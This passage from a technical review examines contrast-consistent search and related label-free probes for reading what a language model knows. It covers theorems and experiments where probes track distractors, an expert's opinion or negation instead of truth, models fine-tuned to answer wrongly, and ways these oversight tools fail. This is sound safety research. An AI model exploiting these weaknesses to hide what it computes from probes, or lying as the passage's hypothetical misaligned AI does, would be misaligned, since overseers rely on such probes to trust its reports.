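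The three-number example shows how both results can hold. The direction (1, 0, 0) makes a good probe because a probe only has to put the two classes on opposite sides of a boundary. Removing that direction leaves (0, 1, 1) for a true statement and (0, −1, −1) for a false one, which are still easy to tell apart. Removing the difference in means, which points along (1, 1, 1), turns every activation into (0, 0, 0).

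Another commenter, Alex Mennen, worked out the general rule. If a feature equals v·h plus a constant, the direction to remove is Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For any direction w perpendicular to Σv, the scores w·h have covariance wᵀΣv = 0 with the feature, so they are linearly unrelated to it. In the example with three numbers, every entry of Σ is 1 if half of the statements are true, so v = (1, 0, 0) gives Σv = (1, 1, 1). Mennen concluded that missing this direction is not a failure of CCS, because it was not trained to find it. Logistic regression has the same limitation and, according to Roger, leaves about as much information behind.

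The ablation only weakly supports Burns's reading of it, that there is functionally one truth-like feature. In the example with two independent features, the difference in means lies along (1, 1). Removing it leaves only the difference between the two numbers, which is zero for 82% of statements and equally likely to be positive or negative for the rest, whether they are true or false. A linear probe therefore falls to chance here too, even though the example has two features with different errors. Another commenter made the same point with simulated data and suggested that the result may come from linear algebra more than from language models.

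The ablation doesn't always work either. It gives both classes the same average, but outliers can make the averages equal even when most scores still separate the classes. For example, if nine true statements score 1 and one scores −9, their average is zero. If ten false statements have the opposite scores, their average is also zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies 18 of the 20 statements correctly. Roger's experiment shows that truth isn't distributed this way in these activations.

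Burns agreed that plain CCS is unsuitable for removing a feature, and suggested averaging the activations in each of the two groups that CCS predicts, then subtracting one average from the other. This approximates the difference in means without labels, but does not determine its sign. Examples placed in the wrong group would shrink the difference, and would also change its direction if they had something in common, such as long questions.

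### Loss on new questions

A histogram near the start of the 2022 paper shows the probabilities that a CCS probe for UnifiedQA gives on COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions. Most are near 0 or 1, as the losses are designed to produce. But the histogram uses the same questions the probe was fitted to, which the paper's first version didn't mention. On held-out questions, Roger found an additional bump around 0.5, and the average loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a constant guess would get.

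The bump comes from pairs in which the probe gives both answers a very low probability or both a very high one. If it outputs 0.05 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No", the consistency loss is 0.88, but the averaged probability is 0.52 and the prediction is still "Yes". Suppose a quarter of the pairs look like this, the loss on the others is near zero, and every prediction is correct. The average loss is then 0.22, which is worse than the constant's, even though the accuracy is 100%. Roger infers that CCS succeeds by finding the part of activation space that contains information about truth, and that the direction itself is not very truth-like. Burns's settings included a small weight penalty, and removing it made the test loss much worse and the accuracy somewhat worse.

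Burns thanked Roger for catching the omission, but he considers the distinction between training and test data less important for a method that doesn't use labels. He regards CCS as a way of clustering questions, so the training data can include the difficult questions. He also cares more about accuracy than loss.

This defence works only when someone can measure the accuracy. On questions nobody can answer, the loss is one of the few measures left. The loss on the training questions is almost uninformative, because a probe on UnifiedQA has 1,024 weights, enough to sort 600 pairs into almost any two groups. Holding out a fifth of the pairs does little harm and reveals this overfitting.

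### Variation across seeds

Roger trained CCS with ten seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting point of training, and found that it settled on roughly the same direction each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate. He counts a cosine of 0.4 between two runs as high. Cosines between random vectors with 1,024 numbers are typically around 0.03, so a cosine of 0.4 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is still an angle of 66 degrees, too wide for the two vectors to be interchangeable outside classification.

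On other data the runs differ in accuracy too. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements, using Llama-2-7b's activations at each statement's full stop. The median run reached 93% and the best 94%, but the worst reached only 48%. DRC, which has no seed, got 89%. Another table in the paper gives the CCS average as 82%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Hardly any runs scored near that average, since most did much better and a few failed completely.

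Reporting only the best seed would hide these failures and use more label information than choosing the sign does. Picking the most accurate of ten seeds uses up to 3.3 bits of label information, and picking the best of 29 layers uses up to 4.9 bits. Keeping the run with the lowest loss uses no labels, but the other runs still show how much the result depended on luck.

### Comparisons to run

All of the following should use the same held-out questions. Methods without a natural sign should all use the same rule to choose one, preferably on a separate set of questions.

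- Score at least a hundred random directions on the normalised pairs. Report their average and the score that 95% of them stay below, because a fitted probe below that score may have found nothing.
- Record the model's own zero-shot answers, with and without calibration. If the probe only matches them, it may still be useful when the output is unreliable, but that needs a test of its own.
- Run PCA on the pair differences, to see whether the CCS losses add anything.
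- Train a logistic regression probe with labels at the same layer and token. If it also scores near chance, the trouble is probably in the model, the layer or the prompt, and another label-free method is unlikely to help.
- Repeat any method with a random start for at least ten seeds. Give the minimum, median and maximum accuracy, mark the run with the lowest held-out loss, and report how often the runs agree on individual questions.

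## When the probe finds something other than truth

Comparing a probe with baselines shows whether it has found anything, but not what. As the question-length example showed, a probe can meet every requirement of CCS without tracking truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, supports this point with two theorems and several experiments in which label-free probes learn something other than truth.

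### Two theorems about the CCS loss

The first theorem applies to any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" half of the pair and 1 − h for the "No" half. Inserting these outputs into the CCS formulas gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

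prediction = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Both losses are squares, so no probe can do better, and this one answers every question according to the feature. Here h records whether a question begins with "Is":

| Question | Right answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Sun a star? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
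| Are cats fish? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The values of h could equally well come from three coin flips. There are eight ways to answer three yes/no questions, and a probe with zero loss exists for each. For 600 questions, the number of ways has 181 digits.

These ideal probes output exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid never reaches. The second theorem therefore starts from any existing probe and any set of target answers. Wherever the existing probe's answer differs from the target, a new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This is the reversal from the earlier worked pair, applied only to those questions. The consistency loss doesn't change, because p⁺ + p⁻ is still the same distance from 1. The symmetric confidence loss, which the theorem uses, doesn't change either, because it takes the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 −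 p⁻, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. The new probe therefore gives the target answers with the same loss as the old one.

Both theorems treat a probe as a list of outputs. They don't show that a linear probe could compute those outputs from a model's activations, or that training would find such a probe. Requiring the probe to be linear is a weak restriction on the training pairs, since a probe often has more weights than there are pairs. It is a stronger restriction when the probe must also work on new questions. A probe fitted to coin flips cannot predict new flips, but a probe for a question's first word could work on new questions if the model represents how a question begins. In practice, CCS risks finding a feature other than truth when the model represents that feature prominently and the feature reverses between the halves of a pair.

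Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must come from inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training prefer one solution over others with the same loss, such as the prompt, the optimiser or the model itself. They also think the burden of proof lies with the method's defenders, since nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else.

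### Inserting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that contains a distracting feature. They tested T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B on three of the 2022 datasets, which cover film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and encyclopedia topics. They fitted each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

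In the first experiment, the researchers put "Banana" after the answer word for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair got the same word. On film reviews with Chinchilla, all the label-free methods identified sentiment well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra word. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the inserted word instead. Many of the CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, but not all.

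This is a severe test, because the probe reads the last token, which is the distracting word. Even so, the right choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla on encyclopedia topics, so PCA and k-means still did well. CCS found the right choice with some seeds and the distracting word with others. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the word than the other two models, though some CCS probes on it also learned the word. Unsupervised probes on T5-11B scored near chance on the topics with either prompt, although a probe trained with labels solved the task.

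The second experiment replaces the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After the review, the prompt gives her opinion, chosen at random, followed by the question "What do you think?" The contrast pair completes "I think it is" with "positive" or "negative". On Chinchilla, the label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. This time CCS did so consistently across seeds, and the problem appeared at every layer tested.

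One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several. The prompt may partly explain it. If everyone copies Alice, her opinion is a sensible prediction of what the next speaker will say, so the probes may have found the most likely continuation of the text. They would still have failed to identify whether the review was positive.

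### How a shared word can pass the consistency test

In the online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out a problem with the interpretation. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so when that word is "Banana", a probe that detects only "Banana" outputs 1 for both. Its consistency loss is then (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible, and its averaged prediction is 0.5. CCS should therefore reject such a probe, and PCA on the differences should not find it either, because the shared word cancels.

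The researchers replied that the probes had learned a combination of the inserted word and the answer word. Let a be 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Their product is 1 in two of the four cases:

| End of the prompt | a | w | a × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
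| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product changes sign within each pair, as CCS requires. It is 1 for the "positive" half of every Banana question and −1 for the "positive" half of every Shed question, so the resulting probe sorts the questions by the inserted word. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h recording the presence of "Banana". Normalisation removes a, which is constant within each half, but leaves the product because it averages zero within each half when the two words are equally common.

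A linear probe can't compute this product from a and w alone. Any weighted sum of a and w, plus a constant, has the same total over the first and last rows as over the two middle rows, but the product totals 2 over the first and last rows and −2 over the middle two. The model must therefore represent the product along its own direction. Logicians call this combination "exclusive or" (XOR) because it depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

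The reader was surprised that a model would represent XORs of unrelated features. The researchers said they had seen this structure in unpublished plots. They suggested it might be useful because separate directions for a, w and their product would let later layers read any yes/no function of the two features linearly. They called the wider claim speculation, and a model has far too many pairs of features to give each its own direction. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites later evidence from Sam Marks that models represent XORs of apparently arbitrary features.

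Truth has the same form here. If s is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, the appended answer is right when a × s = 1. A filter that removed every product involving the answer word would therefore also remove truth.

For Alice's opinion, the product has a simpler meaning, which is 1 when the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is", and −1 when the two differ. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this explanation fits their results equally well. The probe may be detecting only whether two words match, not a representation of what Alice believes. The experiment still shows that a probe can find a prominent feature instead of the one the user wants, but it is weak evidence that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters.

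### An implied opinion and three wordings

The third experiment doesn't state Alice's opinion on the final text, so matching words can't explain its result. The prompt shows Alice choosing which of two topics each short text is about. In the modified version, she answers correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, with the explanation that she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the final texts were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other half. A probe that followed Alice would score well on the other topics and close to zero on companies.

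On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes behaved this way, and the rest gave the right topic. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high on all topics, though the researchers didn't try making Alice's dislike more emphatic.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B gave the right topic, a few scored near chance, and none had close to zero accuracy on companies. PCA was 100% accurate on companies. The model's own answers did follow Alice's opinion, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Label-free methods are meant to exploit this kind of gap, where the probes recover the right topic but the model outputs Alice's choice. The researchers think the results most likely differ from Chinchilla's because of model size, since Alice's opinion was not a prominent feature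 in Mistral's activations. If so, the probes succeeded because they found whatever was most prominent, which is also why they had failed elsewhere.

The fourth experiment by Farquhar and colleagues inserts no distraction and compares three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true. The "literal" prompt first gives instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt gives the same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the default gave the lowest accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. On the other two models the differences were less systematic, and accuracy on T5-11B mostly stayed at chance.

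The paper argues that these instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But instructions to be careful might also change what the model computes, in which case a good probe's results should change too. A labelled probe helps to separate these explanations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. The labelled probe scored 81% under all three wordings. PCA rose from 66% with the default to 79% with either alternative, and CCS from 66% to 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. So the information was about equally easy to read under each wording, but the wording changed how well the label-free methods found it, and a user without labels wouldn't know which wording to prefer.

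### Coherence and belief

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) makes a related argument from probability theory. For any statement x and any property P, such as being widely believed, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals one. A probe could therefore give coherent outputs while tracking whether a statement is both true and widely believed, rather than just whether it is true. The paper argues that checking every axiom of probability would rule out some alternatives but would not single out truth.

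This example is harder for CCS to learn than the formula suggests, because CCS applies one probe to both halves of a pair. "Tomatoes are berries" is true in botany, but few people believe it, so a probe for popular truths outputs 0. It also outputs 0 for "Tomatoes are not berries", which is false. The two outputs add up to 0 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 1. The other example, a probe for what most people believe, avoids this problem because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. That probe would behave like the human simulator in the vault problem, and CCS would not rule it out.

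They also tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, an autoregressive model, using short statements about science and companies paired with their negations. The probes reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.20 that a constant guess would give, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation even though they had normalised the activations. Eight layers earlier, the probe had learned some other feature that was also unrelated to truth.

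The reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which probably helped them detect negation. Subtracting the averages gives both halves the same average raw score under any linear probe. But a network with a hidden layer can still distinguish the halves by how their activations spread around their average. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about linear CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann say accuracy stayed low with the other methods and settings they tried.

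Training with labels did not solve the problem either. Probes with several hidden layers, trained on labelled affirmative statements about other topics, classified 81% to 83% of the science statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Adding the affirmative science statements and 550 negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to between 53% and 60%.

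Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't use them when he buys shares. By this standard, a direction represents the model's belief only if the model uses it.

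### How many truth-like features there are

Burns's plan to list a model's truth-like features and choose among them depends on the model having only a few. He argued that representing whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true might often help a model, but representing whether Bill Gates would call it true would rarely help unless the prompt asked about him. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits to choose the right feature, which means two to eight candidates. He thought needing ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

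He suggested choosing between the features by testing them on questions that a superhuman model could answer but people could not. A feature for what people would say should be near 50% on these questions, while a feature for what the model computes to be true should give confident answers. This test needs a probe whose confidence reflects the model's own, and a CCS probe's confidence does not.

Burns also considers a harder case, in which one candidate feature represents the model's belief and the other represents its prediction of what a misaligned AI would say. The two disagree exactly where that AI would lie. If lying requires keeping track of the lie, these disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. Burns presents this as a rough sketch, and testing it would require having both features first.

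Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many more features that a probe could find instead of truth. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions helps a model predict internet text. All of these beliefs could be logically consistent, and a model has room for many of them because it can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Some might appear only with certain prompts, so a search using one prompt could miss them. A capable model might also represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the question at hand, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Testing a probe on questions with known answers would not show whether it had found that agent's beliefs or the model's own.

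The researchers had little direct evidence that CCS can discover other entities' beliefs. They tried to build a dataset in which CCS would find the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance, but the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The possible causes they listed included a bug, a model that was too weak, and a wrong hypothesis. Afterwards, most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%.

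Readers also debated whether Chinchilla has any knowledge of its own to find. One argued that a model trained only to predict human text contains nothing but simulations of the people who wrote it. Another replied with a story about children who go to the kitchen for cookies, unaware that their father has eaten them. Every child believes the cookies are there, but a good continuation has them find none. Predicting that continuation requires representing the state of the kitchen separately from what the children believe. This supports Burns's view that truth is useful for prediction, but it does not show that a model stores truth in a form that a probe could be used to identify. The researchers accepted that not having models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation.

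Both sides agree that consistency alone leaves several candidates, but they disagree about how much more information is needed to choose among them. Roger's twenty perpendicular probes do not resolve this disagreement, since they may all read the same feature. In a poll of five of the paper's six authors, Farquhar's team put more than 95% on CCS being unlikely to help directly in implementing an alignment strategy, and 70% on the same being true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They said they would become more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, designed a loss whose logic singles out the model's own knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the recovered features.

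### Normalising within clusters

Cluster normalisation addresses the distracting features without trying to settle that dispute. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues designed it to remove products such as a × w while keeping a × s:

1. Run both halves of every pair through the model and record the activation at the last token.
2. Average the two activations in each pair. This cancels features that flip, including the products and truth, and keeps what the halves share, such as the inserted word.
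3. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
4. Within each group, normalise the "positive" halves together and the "negative" halves together, using that group's own averages and standard deviations.
5. Fit CCS or PCA to the result as usual.

In the Banana example, the second step leaves w, so the third step should put the Banana questions in one group and the Shed questions in another. Within the Banana group, a × w is 1 for every "positive" half, so subtracting the group's average, also 1, leaves zero. Within the Shed group, the value and its average are both −1, which again leaves zero. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because each group contains both positive and negative reviews. The same steps remove the distraction caused by Alice's opinion, whether the model represents her beliefs or only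 compares two words.

The researchers fitted each probe 50 times on Mistral-7B, using 70% of the film reviews for training and the rest for testing. They used clusters only for training and applied the ordinary normalisation to the test data, because new questions might not belong to any training cluster.

| Distraction | Labelled probe | PCA, ordinary | PCA, clustered | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered |
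|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94% | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 85% | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% |

With random words, both methods improved from near chance to well above it, but remained at least 13 points below the labelled probe. With Alice's opinion, only CCS improved much. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes scored near chance on the sentiment, but few predicted Alice's opinion. Clustering therefore corrected a somewhat different failure from the one in Chinchilla. Across six models, clustering usually helped, but less with Alice's opinion than with random words. On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it worsened the results with Alice's opinion.

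On CommonClaim, clustering changed accuracy by at most one point under any of the three wordings. No distracting feature separated the questions within a prompt, so the clusters had nothing to remove. A wording used for the whole dataset has the same effect in every pair.

Clustering may not separate examples by a distraction that varies gradually, such as length. Uneven answers are also a bigger risk than in ordinary normalisation, because the researchers allowed clusters as small as five pairs, and five yes/no answers can't split evenly. If four answers are "yes" and one is "no", with truth values of 1 and −1 respectively, the average is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves 0.4 for each "yes" and −1.6 for the "no". Larger clusters reduce accidental imbalances, but not those caused by a topic having mostly true answers.

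Laurito, Maiya and colleagues note that their method assumes the average of a pair contains no information about truth, and that it can't distinguish general knowledge from simulated knowledge. If a model represented both what it computes to be true and what Professor Smith would say, both features would flip within each pair and vary within each cluster, so the normalisation would remove neither.

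## Stress tests closer to real use

Most of the experiments described so far used ordinary questions with an even mix of answers, and models not trained to answer wrongly. Later experiments come closer to the conditions in which people want to use label-free probes, though the researchers still know the answers to the questions.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In 2022, Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable model that gave false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of two-option questions. Each fine-tuned model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, a model trained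 on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects "23 + 45 = 68" and accepts "23 + 45 = 78". A model trained on product reviews calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

To answer as Bob, the model has to compute something other than the truth, but it might compute the truth as well. A probe trained with the right answers on Bob's prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts, so the information was still there. Nobody would have those labels in practice, so in the main test Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where people could check the answers, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

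They report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the average score of a labelled probe on Alice's hard questions, 0.87. The floor is the average score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

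| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on everything, tested on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 81% | 68% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on differences | 66% | 54% | 36% |

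CCS and PCA recovered more than half of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but labelled probes on the same activations recovered about 20 points more. The last column matters most for the case against labels, because Burns had argued that a label-free method can include the difficult questions in its training data. When Mallen and colleagues trained the two methods on both names and all levels of difficulty, the methods lost much of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

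A possible reason is that truth and the model's answer coincide on Alice's questions, so both contribute to the same direction. On Bob's questions they differ, and Bob's rule becomes a second feature that flips within each pair. The paper did not test this explanation.

At later layers, labelled probes sometimes followed the model's output, so their readings matched Bob's errors when the prompt contained his name. The label-free probes, CCS and PCA, had the advantage of rarely doing this, and their scores on Alice's easy questions predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones well. A user with a few labelled easy questions could estimate how well such a probe would transfer, although the estimate would often be low. To avoid the later layers, Mallen and colleagues read each probe at the earliest layer where it reached at least 95% of its best gain over chance on the type of data it was trained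 on.

Varied wording hurt the label-free methods far more than the labelled ones. When the researchers gave Mistral 7B the questions in at least ten different templates, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, slightly below the floor. PCA fell from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52% and PCA to 64%.

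These results are encouraging about what a model keeps in its activations, but the training made the test easier. Every quirky model was also trained to answer the same kind of question correctly under the name Alice. A model trained to make the error in every context would have had less need to compute the right answer. Bob's errors are also simple mistakes, and the training did not reward models for hiding what they had computed.

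### Uneven answers

The earlier normalisation example had two yes-answers and two no-answers. The table shows what happens to the truth values of the "Yes" halves with other mixtures of yes- and no-answers.

| Right answers | Truth values | Average | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| two yes, two no | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| three yes, one no | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
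| four yes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With three yes-answers, a threshold at zero still classifies every question correctly, but the yes-questions are only half as far from it as before. With four, the normalised activations no longer contain any information about truth. In general, if a share π of the answers is yes, the yes-questions lie at 2(1 − π) and the no-questions at −2π.

Real activations are noisy, so a smaller distance from zero means more errors. Suppose the noise along the truth direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a balanced set, about 2% of questions fall on the wrong side of zero. If 90% of the answers are yes, the yes-questions are centered only 0.2 from zero, and 34% of them fall on the wrong side. The probe is about 69% accurate, while answering "yes" to everything would be right 90% of the time.

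The forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* came out of an attempt to replicate the 2022 experiments, which had used only balanced datasets. The researchers unbalanced some of the datasets by removing questions with a particular answer, then ran CCS again. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the drop was milder and became considerable at 10/90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust. As an example of a risky use, the post describes asking whether each of a model's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, since the right answer should nearly always be no.

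The fall in AUROC suggests a second problem. Subtracting the averages shifts every question's score by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking along a fixed direction. The worse ranking therefore means that CCS has probably also found a worse direction, because truth now accounts for less of the variation in the normalised data. Choosing a better threshold would not fix this.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the probes' training set of GSM8K maths problems from 0% to 100%. They scored each probe by how well it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set. When all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set. This surprised the researchers, because normalisation should remove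 the truth signal in both cases.

Perhaps the model represents some incorrect solutions as more clearly wrong than others. If two incorrect solutions have truth values of −3 and −1, subtracting their average of −2 leaves −1 and 1, so they still differ along the truth direction. Correct solutions may differ less from one another. This would explain the asymmetry, but nobody has tested it.

The next dataset is closer to a task people would use such a probe for. It contains sequences of computer commands, each labelled safe or malicious, and the training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99% and 100%, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe with labels on an easy, unrelated task, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe never trains on the command sequences, so their mixture cannot affect it. It reached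 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with a balanced training set had reached 0.75.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that performance on the commands was already low with balanced data. The team attributes this to prominent features unrelated to safety, such as length.

Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the training set with rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers. The classifier would need to recognise at least some of the rare cases, and it could itself pick up a feature other than truth.

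### Features more prominent than truth

The distractor experiments of 2023 used random words and an invented expert. Canavan and colleagues ran similar experiments with features that cause trouble in real use. They tested CCS and PCA, and added the easy-to-hard probe and methods that read the model's answers directly.

In their version of GSM8K, the prompt shows two solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect, and claims that the first is more correct. They then added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

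- A professor agrees with the solution's answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points.
- The solution contains extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- The solution uses the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

The researchers hypothesise that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Cluster normalisation had helped with a similar opinion in Mistral-7B, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA here.

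The next two datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the political labels, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still agreed more with the political labels for every method except ensembles of PCA directions, described below.

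Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method but one tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The exception was a method based on the model's own answers.

So naming the concept in the prompt does not ensure that a method finds it. The result on LIAR may also be because an 8-billion-parameter model does not contain enough information to determine whether many of these political claims are correct. If truth is only weakly present in the activations, another feature can easily be more prominent.

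### Questions without a right answer

A good probe should be uncertain when a question has no factual answer or lies beyond the model's ability. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The maths solutions should score very high or very low, and the political claims should score in between.

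They measure this with a relative confidence, the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, P for the scores of the political claims, and μ for the average of each set. Relative confidence is 94% if the maths scores are 2 or −2, the political scores are 0.5 or −0.5, and both averages are zero. It falls to 50% if the political scores are also 2 or −2. It is 5% if a probe only separates the two subjects, with maths scores around 3, political scores around −3, and a variance of 1 for each.

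Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the maths solutions was above 0.8. CCS separated maths from politics. A prompting method ranked the maths solutions well but also labelled all the politically liberal claims correct, so a user would have seen confident answers to questions that have no correct answer. The researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that the abrupt difference between the subjects partly caused the failures.

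### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. Truth may be among a model's prominent features without being the most prominent, so for the first remedy they combined 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the top PCA components.

In one version, the algorithm adds directions to the ensemble one at a time. It uses each direction to label the training questions, and if at least half of those labels differ from the current ensemble's, it reverses the direction's sign before adding it so that the directions don't cancel out. This requires no ground-truth labels, but most of the directions can still track the wrong feature.

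The second remedy adds labelled data from the easy number comparisons. One way is to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. The CCS loss is supposed to find features that matter in the hard data, and the labels are supposed to rule out features unrelated to truth. The other way is to weight the directions in an ensemble by their AUROC on the easy task. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times as much weight as one with 0.6.

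The PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR, where all the other methods failed, but they did not help on Civil Comments. Weighting PCA components by the easy task gave a poor ranking of the maths solutions in the mixture of maths and politics. The researchers rescaled the directions to stop those with the largest variance from dominating, but this worsened the results with the professor's opinion. No method did well on all three challenges, so a user would need labels to find out which remedy suited a new dataset.

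Easy labelled data helped most on the command sequences, but training on easy questions works less well when they differ too much from the hard ones, according to a remark on *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, an earlier post by several of the same researchers. The same easy task can also be enough for one model and not for another, as the gap between the two Llama models on the commands shows.

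### Using the model's answers instead of its activations

The same problem has another possible solution, which is to use what the model outputs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. For each example, the algorithm puts the other labelled examples into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to this example's label. It then computes a score for the whole set:

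score = α · Σ log P(label of one example, given all the others) − number of contradictions

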